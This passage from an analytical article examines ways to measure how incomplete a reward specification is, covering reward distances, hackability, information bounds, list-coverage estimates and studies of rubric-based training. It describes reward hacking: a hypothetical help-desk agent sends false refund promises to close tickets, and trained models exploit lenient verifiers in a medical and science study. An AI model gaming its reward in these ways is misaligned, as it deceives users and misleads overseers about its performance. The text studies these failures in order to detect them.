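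With coverage from a random policy, Mirage was at a distance of 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the learned functions. With coverage from an expert policy, the distance was 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. But a policy trained on Mirage scored −30, about as low as one trained on the worst of the learned functions. Neither the random policy nor the expert went near the spot often enough for it to affect the distance much. A mixture of the two did, because the expert's moves led around the wall and the random moves then strayed from the path to the goal. With coverage from this mixture, the distance rose to 0.40.

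The mixture worked well, but it included a policy that was already expert at the true task, and Gleave and colleagues knew there was a fault to find. They generally advise covering all plausible transitions broadly. An evaluator could also train a policy on the specification and add its moves to the mixture, which would very likely have exposed Mirage. But the evaluator would then have to train a policy after all, and would cover only the loopholes that policy finds.

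Coverage cannot make up for a gap in the state description. EPIC and STARC compare reward functions defined over the same states and actions. If the description of a help desk's state doesn't record whether customer files still exist, no reward function over those states can penalise deleting them. The function that the evaluator treats as the true reward would then have the same omission as the specified reward, and the distance between the two could be 0.

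### Measuring against a stand-in

Sometimes a true reward exists but is impractical to query often. Gleave and colleagues suggest querying it a limited number of times, building a stand-in reward function from the answers, and comparing specifications with the stand-in. EPIC allows this because it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two reward functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

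Suppose the specification is 0.10 from the stand-in, and the stand-in is at most 0.05 from the truth. By the triangle inequality, the evaluator then knows that the specification is between 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 and 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 from the truth, provided that all three distances use the same coverage distribution.

This shows that the specification is not equivalent to the true reward, but it may not be enough to choose between candidates. Another specification at 0.08 from the stand-in would lie between 0.03 and 0.13 from the true reward, so either of the two could be closer to it.

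The figure of 0.05 is itself a distance from the true reward, so someone has to query the true reward to establish it. Without that figure, both the stand-in and the specification could be any distance from the true reward between 0 and 1. Comparing the stand-in with a second stand-in would only measure the distance between those two. People who build a benchmark can do this work once, because they wrote the true reward and can evaluate it on any case they like. When the objective exists only in someone's mind, that person has to answer the queries. If the help-desk firm's manager answers without knowing that a policy deletes customer records, the stand-in will omit the deletion, as the specification does, and neither the 0.10 nor the 0.05 will reflect it.

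### Hackability

Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger proposed a yes-or-no test in 2022. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it, two reward functions R and R′ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π).

The charging robot's specification is hackable with respect to the true reward because the two functions rank a pair of policies in opposite ways. Staying at the dock earns 10 under the true reward but 1 under the specification, while shuttling in and out earns 5.3 under both.

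Almost every imperfect specification fails this test. The 2022 paper proved that if the set of policies contains an open set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or at least one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all policies, including those that choose between actions at random, meets this condition. The result holds because, unless the two functions always increase in the same direction, some small change to a policy raises its value under one and lowers it under the other.

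The help-desk example shows why hackability is a poor scale. The specification rewards x, the number of tickets closed, while the firm wants x + w·y, where y is customers' goodwill. Suppose w is only 0.01. Policy A is the best of the three by either measure, so the specification causes no regret. Now let the program choose between policies at random. If it follows A 50.1 per cent of the time and C the rest, its average x is 7.006, slightly more than the 7 it would get from B, but its value to the firm is 6.996, slightly less than B's 7. That reversal makes the specification hackable, though the differences are only a few thousandths of a point. The specification is also hackable at w = 3, where the regret is 18, so the test does not distinguish between the two cases.

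Unhackability is less restrictive for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the 2022 theorem about these sets, which had omitted a condition on the policies' visit counts. A policy's visit counts are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If the visit counts of a finite set of policies do not all lie on a single line, then for any reward function there is another, non-trivial one that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. The theorem needs this condition because, with only two policies, a second reward function can only agree with the first, reverse it or score both policies equally.

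Even so, an unhackable specification may cause regret. Suppose that the help-desk program can follow only A, B or C, without mixing them, and that the firm cares only about x, which is 10 under A, 7 under B and 4 under C. A specification that gives 5 points to A, 5 to B and 1 to C doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it is unhackable. But because A and B score the same, a program that maximises the specification may follow B, which leads to a regret of 3.

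*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the yes-or-no notion restrictive and develops a graded one. It studies world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions, and counts a reversal only if both rankings favour their preferred policy by more than a tolerance ε. The same idea applies to reward functions. In the help-desk example with mixing allowed, the reversals disappear once ε is above about 0.005 if w is 0.01, but not until ε reaches 6 if w is 3. This graded measure is far more useful than a yes-or-no answer, but calculating it requires knowing w.

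### How much information does the specification contain?

One measure has an upper limit that an evaluator can calculate without the true reward. Marklund and colleagues use the mutual information I(r*; r̂) to measure, in bits, how much a proxy reward r̂ reveals about the true reward r*. If the designer's message M has k bits, and the proxy depends on the true reward only through that message, then

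k ≥ H(M) ≥ I(M; r̂) ≥ I(r*; r̂).

The entropy H(M) cannot exceed k, because k bits can distinguish at most 2^k messages. Since the proxy is derived from the message, it cannot contain more information about the objective than the message does, so it contains at most k bits. If the designer can vary the message's length to suit the objective, nearly the same limit applies, with the average length in place of k.

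An instruction of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, supplies no more than 8,000 bits about the intention. Answers to 100,000 yes-or-no questions that the designer fixed in advance supply no more than 100,000 bits. The limit depends on what counts as the message. A language model that receives a short instruction has already learned a great deal from its training text about what people want. An evaluator can count that text as part of the message, which raises the limit enormously, or treat it as background knowledge that narrows the distribution of possible objectives, which leaves less for the instruction to convey.

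The number of bits does not measure completeness. The reward function −r* contains exactly as much information about r* as r* itself does, but it selects the worst policy. Some bits are also more useful than others. The help-desk manager's two answers supplied at most 2 bits, which were enough to identify B as the best of the three policies on x and y. A message giving the fourth to the twentieth decimal places of w would contain more than 50 bits but would be almost no help in choosing between them.

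A specification could still contain too little information to be safe. Marklund and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of bits required, (1/p) × D(V ‖ q). They assume that the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy without restraint, and that the values of outcomes are independent of one another and of what the environment makes attainable. They also assume that an outcome's value does not depend on how the agent brought it about, that the safety threshold V is at least q, and that the designer settles the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and gives no feedback afterwards.

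The result depends especially heavily on whether different outcomes are independent. The earlier example, where an agent had a one-in-a-million chance of attaining any particular outcome, required 2.3 million bits, far more than an 8,000-bit instruction contains. But if whole groups of outcomes share a value, and an agent could reach one of the groups half the time, the same formula would give a requirement of fewer than 5 bits.

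Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping would solve the designer's problem in practice. They discuss a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, where each outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so a group is about as hard to reach as any of its members. This is exactly true if the environment is deterministic and all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same circumstances. It is much less plausible for broad groups. Any particular record of a year's operation is extremely unlikely, but an agent could keep the grid running in a vast number of ways, and some would be available in almost any circumstances.

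The bound also doesn't cover designers who keep answering questions while the system works. They can judge the outcomes that turn out to be attainable, and Marklund and colleagues expect this to reduce how much a designer has to specify in advance. An evaluator who rejects an instruction as too short therefore assumes that the designer won't answer questions later and that the designer's preferences don't fall into a few broad groups, but the instruction's length is not evidence for either assumption.

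## Can a list of everything that matters replace the intention?

A firm that could not write down its true reward could still list the things it cares about. For the help desk, these might include fast replies, correct answers, customers' goodwill and the safety of their records. An evaluator can then score the specification by the share of these things it mentions. This is far easier than constructing a true reward, but the score has the same weakness as Zowghi and Gervasi's ratio because it treats every omission as equally serious.

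### What an omission can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) examine omissions of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy reward function that depends on only J of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another. Each attribute has a minimum. The robot keeps improving its proxy score as long as the limits allow. If it settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum, because keeping it any higher would use resources that could raise the score.

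A specification that covers one attribute out of two can do great damage or none, depending on how much of the rewarded attribute the program gains by sacrificing the other. Suppose the help-desk firm values tickets (x) and goodwill (y) equally, so its total is x + y. Both stand at 0 today, and the specification still rewards only x. Suppose also that limited staff time imposes a curved limit, e^x + e^y ≤ 2. However much goodwill the program sacrifices, x cannot rise above 0.69. If goodwill can fall no lower than −10, the program will drive it there and leave the firm with a total of about −9.3. If the floor is −1,000, the total will be about −999.3. Now replace the curved limit with a straight one, x + y ≤ 0. Each lost point of goodwill then allows a full point of x, so a program that wastes nothing keeps the firm's total at 0 however low goodwill falls.

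Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Their result concerns the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person. With the curved limit this set is bounded, because neither x nor y can exceed 0.69, so neither can be very low if the total is to reach u. With the straight limit the set is unbounded. If the set is closed and bounded for every u, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person with no more than u, however low u is. If the set is not closed and bounded for every u, this guarantee fails.

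An incomplete proxy can also do well at first. In the paper's example, a website's designer wants the highest possible sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, its total value is 16. On the way to maximising the proxy, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which is worth 20 and is the best state available. But if no attribute can fall below zero, it finishes at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which is worth 14.1. The same proxy, still covering only two of the four attributes, would improve a site that started at 3, 3, 3 and 3, raising its total from 12 to 14.1.

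Two remedies work in this model. The robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Or the person can keep replacing the proxy with one based on the attributes that matter most at that moment, which helps if the robot moves slowly and wastes nothing. But the model assumes that the person knows all L attributes and only lacks a way to convey them all at once, whereas a real firm cannot include an attribute in the next proxy if it has never thought of it.

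### An incompleteness ratio and a distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the count into a definition. If quality has N dimensions and the evaluation covers K of them, its incompleteness is

κ = (N − K)/N.

They also define a distortion index for each dimension. In their model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions. The principal, the person it works for, gives dimension i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a weight rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the principal's own objective, which the system has partly absorbed. The system then acts as if a covered dimension had the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, and an uncovered one (1 − λ)wᵢ. Dividing by the true weight gives the index:

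Dᵢ = λ(rᵢ/wᵢ) + (1 − λ) if the evaluation covers dimension i

Dᵢ = 1 − λ if it does not

For example, let λ be 0.5, and let the quality achieved on each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it.

| Dimension | True weight | Evaluation's weight | Distortion index | Best share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 5% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 76% | 79% |
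| Confidentiality | 2 | none | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |

The index correctly identifies confidentiality as the dimension the system neglects most. Wang and Huang also claim that, if effort is equally productive in every dimension, a higher index means more effort, and a covered dimension with an index below 1 gets less effort than it should. The table contradicts both claims. Speed has the highest index but gets far less effort than accuracy, because accuracy matters more. Accuracy has an index below 1 but gets more than its best share, because it receives some of the effort taken from confidentiality. In this example, the index does correctly rank the dimensions by how their actual shares compare with their best shares.

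The ratio κ is a poor guide to how much value the principal loses. In the table κ is 0.33, and the principal loses 3 per cent of the best attainable value to misdirected effort. If the task had 97 further dimensions, all uncovered and each with a true weight of 0.01, κ would be 0.98 and the loss would still be 3 per cent. This weakens one of Wang and Huang's main conclusions, that distortion must grow with κ. They count at least one dimension for every tool that a system can use and one for every pair of tools that interact, so 20 tools that all interact give at least 210 dimensions. They argue that evaluation budgets won't grow as fast and that κ will approach 1 as systems acquire more tools. That may well happen, but distortion need not grow with κ if most of the pairs hardly matter.

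An evaluator needs both weights to calculate the index for a covered dimension. The evaluator can get the evaluation's weight from the reward model, by differentiating it or by changing its inputs and watching the score. The true weight is part of the intended objective. Wang and Huang propose to estimate it through expert elicitation or user studies. They propose to identify the dimensions from domain expertise, the literature and user research. The index then compares the specification with the views of the people consulted. If none of them mentions confidentiality, its row disappears from the table, and the evaluator finds that the evaluation covers both remaining dimensions and that κ is 0.

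### How finely to divide the list

Even when everyone agrees on what matters, κ can change with how an evaluator groups the features, while the specification and its author's wishes stay the same. Suppose a specification covers 8 of the 10 features listed, so κ is 0.20. One of the missing features is privacy, which the evaluator could split into the collection, storage, sharing, retention and deletion of data. Then 6 of 14 features would be missing, and κ would be 0.43. If the evaluator instead merged privacy with the other missing feature, 1 of 9 would be missing, and κ would be 0.11. If the evaluator split only the eight covered features, each into five, 2 of 42 would be missing, and κ would be 0.05.

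Wang and Huang acknowledge that N depends on how the analyst divides up quality, but reply that their results require only that K be smaller than N. That is a reasonable defence of their theorem that some distortion will occur, but it doesn't make κ a usable measurement.

Weighting the features by importance removes this particular problem if the evaluator divides a feature's weight among its parts. If privacy carries 10 per cent of the total weight and is split into five entries, those entries share the 10 per cent, and the specification's weighted coverage stays the same. But if people rate every entry from 1 to 10, splitting privacy into five entries could give it about five times as much weight.

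Weighted coverage doesn't measure regret, even when the weights are well-behaved. Tickets and goodwill had equal weight in the help-desk example, so the specification's weighted coverage was 50 per cent whether the program ruined the firm or did it no harm. Weights can also change as a system works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility of a little more of it, relative to the resources needed to produce that extra amount. When returns diminish, sensitivity is low for anything the firm has plenty of. A firm with loyal customers may therefore sincerely rate goodwill as a minor concern, then find that it matters a great deal once the program has used up most of it.

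Nobody can assign a weight to something that isn't on the list, which is a problem if people leave out important things. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested whether they do. Business students were asked to list every objective relevant to choosing a school, as if they had not yet chosen one. They then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the relevant ones, marked those that matched their own entries and ranked the ten most important.

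The 62 students who completed the task correctly listed 7.4 objectives on average, then ticked 13.6 on the master list. They had thought of 6.0 of these unaided and recognised the other 7.6 only on seeing them. They did better on the objectives that mattered most to them, but on average they missed 1.4 of their top five and 4.0 of their top ten. Seventy-one per cent missed at least one of their top five, and 10 per cent missed the most important one. Unfamiliarity with the subject is not a good explanation for these omissions, because the students had made the decision themselves.

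A ready-made list may prompt people to tick things they don't much care about, which would exaggerate the omissions. On the other hand, the researchers compiled the master list by brainstorming and talking to earlier students, so the study could not detect an objective that nobody had thought of. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), by the same researchers, traces omissions to two causes: people don't consider a wide enough range of objectives, and they don't think hard enough within the range they do consider. Giving people the names of categories lengthened their lists, as did warning them that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do better. Bond and colleagues found no loss of quality. An evaluator can therefore get a better list by prompting people in these ways, but still needs a way to judge how much is missing from it.

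### Estimating what nobody listed

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from the animals they trap. In capture–recapture, they trap some animals, mark and release them, trap again, and count how many in the second catch carry marks. If most do, the first catch probably included most of the population. Software engineers have borrowed the method to estimate how many faults remain in a document after several people have inspected it. *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates this use of the method to 1992.

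Suppose that two teams separately list the considerations that a specification ought to cover. One team lists 20 and the other lists 15, with 10 in common, so together they have found 25. The larger list contains two-thirds of the smaller one. If it also contains two-thirds of everything that matters, the total is 30. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ items with m in common, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

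N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m.

By this estimate, both teams have missed the same 5 considerations. A specification that includes 18 of the 25 known considerations covers 72 per cent of the combined list but 60 per cent of the estimated total. The formula can be biased when the numbers are small. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) prefer Chapman's correction, which here gives an estimated total of 29.5.

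Now suppose there are 20 more considerations that neither team could have thought of. The true total is then 50, and the specification's score should be 36 per cent. The lists and their overlap are unchanged, so the estimated total is still 30.

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate assumes that the lists are independent, so that an item's presence on one doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Teams that have read the same handbook, or two language models with shared blind spots, will tend to overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. If the teams divide the subject between them, they will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. The method also assumes that the population of items stays fixed while the teams work. A customer who thinks of emergencies halfway through, as the owner of the automatic gate might have done, adds to that population.

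The remaining assumption is that all considerations are equally easy to find. If 20 are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of appearing on each list, and 40 are hard, with a 10 per cent chance, each team will list about 22 and the two lists will share about 16.6. The formula then gives an estimated total of about 29, less than half the true total of 60. This happens even if the teams never communicate, because both tend to find the easy considerations.

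An evaluator who could tell the two groups apart could apply the formula to each and recover 20 and 40. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) builds on the same idea. Its method requires only that two known lists be independent among items that share the same measured characteristics. In this example, though, the teams would share only 0.4 hard items on average. They would often share none, and the formula would then divide by zero. Sorting the items also doesn't help count considerations that no team has any chance of finding.

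The evaluator also has to decide whether two differently worded entries are the same consideration, which brings back the problem of dividing the list. If a stricter reading reduced the overlap from 10 to 8, the estimated total would rise to 37.5, and the specification's 18 considerations would be 48 per cent of it. If a looser reading increased the overlap to 12, the total would fall to 25, and the same 18 would be 72 per cent.

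A little algebra shows how much depends on independence. Let n₀ be the number of considerations on neither list. Ten are on both, 10 are only on the longer list and 5 are only on the shorter one. Statisticians measure the association between the lists by the odds ratio,

α = (10 × n₀) / (10 × 5), so n₀ = 5α.

If the two lists are independent, α is 1, so there are 5 considerations that neither team has listed and the total is 30. If α is 5, there are 25 that neither has listed and the total is 50. The two lists contain no information about α, because calculating it requires n₀, the number of considerations missing from both.

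A third team would not remove the difficulty. An item could be present on or absent from each of the three lists, which gives eight combinations, and the evaluator would see all of them except absence from all three. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain that every such estimate needs an untestable assumption about how the observed items relate to the unobserved ones. Common models for three lists, for instance, assume that there is no three-way interaction. Models that fit the observed data equally well can give totals that differ by any amount. This is the two-objectives argument again, with the number of missing considerations in place of the author's intention. They advise that if nobody can justify an assumption for the data at hand, "no estimate of the population size should be produced".

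### How the estimates performed in software

Every real inspection violates some of the assumptions, so engineers have tested how much the violations matter. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections by software professionals at a NASA centre. The requirements documents contained between 15 and 29 known defects, which earlier developers had made and the experimenters had put back. Six to eight people independently inspected each document. The researchers formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared each group's estimate with the known number of defects.

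The estimates were usually too low. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate for pairs of inspectors had a median error of −44.8 per cent, and the corresponding method for three inspectors had a median error of −34.5 per cent. If the two teams' estimate of 30 considerations were too low by the median error for pairs, the true total would be about 54, and the specification would score 33 per cent instead of 60. Briand and colleagues advise using at least four inspectors and a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. With four or more inspectors, such methods had median errors between 5 and 16 per cent.

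Correcting for the usual error did not fix the smaller groups' estimates. Briand and colleagues scaled up each estimate by the factor that would have been right for the other documents. For pairs, this roughly tripled the variance of the Lincoln–Petersen estimates. Estimates that had been far too low remained well below the truth, and those that had been nearly right became too high.

The direction of the error is also unpredictable. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, using requirements documents from a student project with naturally occurring defects. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns of occasional extreme errors in both directions, which make it hard to know whether to trust any one estimate.

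An inaccurate estimate may still help an evaluator decide whether to look further. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations of two-person inspections, Chapman's estimate led to better decisions about reinspecting a document than a policy of never reinspecting. An evaluator could likewise treat a small overlap between two teams' findings as a reason to consult a third team, without assigning a number to the specification's completeness.

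The researchers in the NASA experiment could check the estimates against a list of known defects, but a specification's author has no such list. The researchers' list was itself a substitute for the full set, because it contained only the defects people had found by the end of development. If any remained undiscovered, the estimates were even further below the true number.

### Predicting the next discovery

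A more modest question is how likely the next observation is to reveal something new. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this question to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of test inputs for other software. The paper treats each input as an animal and each distinct behaviour it triggers, such as a path through the code, as a species. The number of species seen only once or twice then helps estimate how many remain undiscovered.

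The same calculation could apply to a specification. Suppose the help-desk firm asks 200 customers to name one thing that matters to them and receives 25 different answers, 8 of them given by only one customer each. A standard formula divides these single mentions by the number of customers, so the chance that the next customer will name something new is about 8/200, or 4 per cent. If 4 other answers were given by exactly two customers each, a common estimate of the total number of different answers is 25 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 33. The 4 per cent figure is easier to check because the firm can ask another 100 customers and see whether about four, or slightly fewer, name something not among the original 25 answers.

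Böhme tested such estimates on six open-source programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. Their bias was fairly low and shrank as the number of inputs grew, even though the statistical model does not allow for how the fuzzer chose new inputs, which was based partly on what earlier ones had revealed. The estimates did better than capture–recapture did with two or three inspectors, probably in part because a fuzzer supplies far more observations.

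His estimates cover only behaviours that the fuzzer can reach and the accompanying analysis can recognise. The survey is limited in a similar way. If customers don't know about the deleted records, asking more of them will bring the estimated chance of a new answer close to zero without revealing the problem. The estimate also doesn't measure how important a new answer would be. If the chance of one is 1 per cent, it could be about the colour of a button or the loss of every customer's file.

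## Can judgements of individual outputs replace the intention?

People can recognise more of what they want than they can list, as the business students did when they saw the master list of objectives. An evaluator can use this ability by asking a specification's author to accept or reject individual outputs, without requiring her to write down a reward function or a list of what matters.

A specification is incomplete if its author rejects even one output that satisfies it, as with the list [1,1,3,4] and the request to remove duplicates. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, from MBPP, a collection of short programming problems. The instruction is to return true if a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". A program that returns true for `aa_bb_cc` follows that wording, but the collection's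 hidden solution accepts exactly two sequences. An author who wanted exactly two would reject the program, so the instruction is incomplete for her, whatever else she wants.

The proof fails if the output didn't satisfy the specification, because then whoever checked it made the error. It also fails if the author misunderstood what the output does, or if her criteria change from one verdict to the next. Accepting `aa_bb`, by contrast, is consistent with both readings of the instruction, as is accepting a thousand texts that each have one underscore.

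### How much a run of acceptances proves

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 outputs at random and the author accepts them all. If 1 per cent of outputs were bad, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent, so the evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent are bad. After n acceptances and no rejections, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 acceptances and one in a million takes about 3 million. If the author rejects one of the original 300 outputs, the limit rises only to about 1.6 per cent.

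This limit holds whatever form the objective takes, whereas the help-desk manager's verdicts narrowed the range of regret only if we assumed that the firm's objective was x + w·y. But the limit applies only to outputs drawn the same way as the sample, and a system that maximises its score under a specification doesn't draw its outputs at random.

Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the replies the help-desk program might write promise a refund that the firm will never pay. Customers who receive one close their tickets at once, so these replies score higher than any honest reply. A random sample of 300 replies has about a 22 per cent chance of containing none of them (0.995^300 ≈ 0.22). In that case, the evaluator would correctly report a failure rate below 1 per cent. But if the program writes 1,000 replies to each customer and sends the one with the highest score, about 99 per cent of customers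 receive a false promise, because one such reply among the 1,000 is enough.

If the false promises scored lower than the honest replies, the same program would almost never send a false promise, but the failure rate in a random sample would still be 0.5 per cent.

A larger random sample would give some protection, but it would have to be very large. To be 95 per cent confident that the top-ranked of 1,000 replies is bad at most 5 per cent of the time, wherever the bad replies rank, the evaluator would have to accept about 58,000 sampled replies and reject none. Judging the replies that the program would actually send would reveal the problem with far fewer judgements, since the first one would almost certainly be a false promise.

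Even so, the firm can learn little from verdicts on those replies about what a more thorough search would find. Suppose it fixes the false promises, but one reply in a million has some other fault and scores higher than the rest. Such replies would make up 0.1 per cent of those sent, and 300 judged replies would include none of them 74 per cent of the time. A program that chose the best of a million replies would send one 63 per cent of the time.

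Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turn this into a procedure. They train a policy on a reward function that a person wrote, then ask a judge to compare the policy's behaviour with that of a trusted reference policy. They use the answers to learn a correction to add to the reward function. Then they train a new policy and ask again, so each round of questions is about whatever the latest policy has learned to exploit.

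The method keeps the correction small when the original reward function already ranks a pair as the judge does. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the rejected behaviour, on the theory that most reward hacking comes from overrating bad behaviour. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. But the judges were simulated, so the results don't show how well the method copes with a person who overlooks something.

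### Questions that divide the candidates

A person can judge only a small number of outputs, so the choice of outputs matters. Fakhoury and colleagues built a system called TiCoder that looks for cases where plausible answers differ. A language model writes many candidate programs for one request, along with many tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. If a candidates pass a test and b fail it, the test gets the score

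min(a, b) / max(a, b).

With five candidates, a test that two of them pass scores 2/3, and a test that all five pass scores 0. The user sees the highest-scoring test and decides whether its expected result is right. TiCoder then discards the candidates that conflict with her answer. If a test splits the candidates evenly, either answer removes half of them, so seven such questions could be enough to single out one candidate in 100.

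In Lahiri's example, a user asks for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder asks whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should produce [2,2], and the user says no. The system then drops every program that keeps the repeated 2. The user may not have thought about repeated elements before she saw this case.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the approach with 15 programmers, most of them from academia, although Lahiri later described them as professional developers. Each programmer did three tasks. In each task, one of five suggested programs was correct and the other four contained bugs that a language model had produced. The programmers used a different assistant for each task:

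| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs and asks nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First asks whether two tests are right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First asks for the expected results of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40 to 84 per cent was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64 per cent and the differences in time were not. Each assistant handled only 15 tasks, so the percentages are rough. The benchmark supplied the right answers, so the study measured how well people apply an intention that someone else has described to them. This is easier to check than whether their verdicts express an intention of their own.

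Some participants gave wrong answers. One test asked for the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who was shown the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question.

They also ran TiCoder on hundreds of benchmark problems, using each problem's reference solution to simulate a user who never makes a mistake. With OpenAI's GPT-4-32k on the MBPP problems, the top-ranked program was correct 67 per cent of the time without questions, 82 per cent after one yes-or-no question and 84 per cent after five. At least one of the 100 candidates was correct for 87 per cent of the problems. More questions could not have raised TiCoder's accuracy above 87 per cent, because it only chooses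 among these candidates.

The same restriction applies to finding gaps. If all 100 candidates for "remove duplicates" keep one copy of each number, every test scores 0, and the scores give no basis for TiCoder to ask about [1,2,3,2,4] before a list with no repeats. Its questions reveal ambiguities that the language model resolves in more than one way, but they may never reveal a misreading that all the candidates share.

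### Verifier errors and rubric omissions

Developers cannot read every response that a language model produces during training, so they often write a rubric for each question and have another model, the verifier, apply it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined how this kind of training affects the quality of the responses. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. The reward was the total weight of the criteria that the verifier marked as met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A response that met criteria worth 5 and 2 points but missed one worth 3 would earn 0.7.

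A poor response can earn a high reward for two reasons. The verifier may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, which is an error in applying the specification. Or the response may meet the criteria but be poor in a way none of them covers, which is a gap in the specification. To separate these, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in training. The panel exposed verifier errors by applying the same rubrics to the same responses as the verifier. It exposed omissions by comparing the trained model's responses with the original model's, both with and without the rubric.

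The researchers checked for verifier errors every 25 training steps. They took the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

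Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, treated implied claims as stated, or accepted on-topic responses that lacked the required point.

Tests on ordinary responses gave little indication of how badly GPT-4o-mini would do in training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 score of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, where 100 means perfect agreement. The gap between the models was far larger in training, where the policy had thousands of opportunities to find whatever the verifier overrated.

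The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on the same test, about as close to the experts as GPT-OSS-120B, so the panel may sometimes have been wrong when it disagreed with GPT-OSS-120B. This makes the 15 to 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B less certain than the steep rise for GPT-4o-mini, which is also supported by results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. On that benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

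Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect, without a panel, when training has stopped helping. They let the model see the rubric while writing answers, then calculated how much less probable those answers were when the model saw only the question. The difference shrinks as the model learns to answer as if it had the rubric. Within each run, its correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. But the difference measures how closely the model follows the rubric, so it cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out.

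### When judges put the rubric aside

In the run with medical questions and the stronger verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without the rubric. The paper's count of individual prompts, which excludes ties, gives 86 and 82 per cent. In that count, the trained model won by the rubric but lost without it on 304 of 432 prompts.

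The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model had become worse:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

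Completeness here means how much of the question a response covers, not whether the specification is complete. The overall rating fell in all four main runs, but less than half as much with the stronger verifier.
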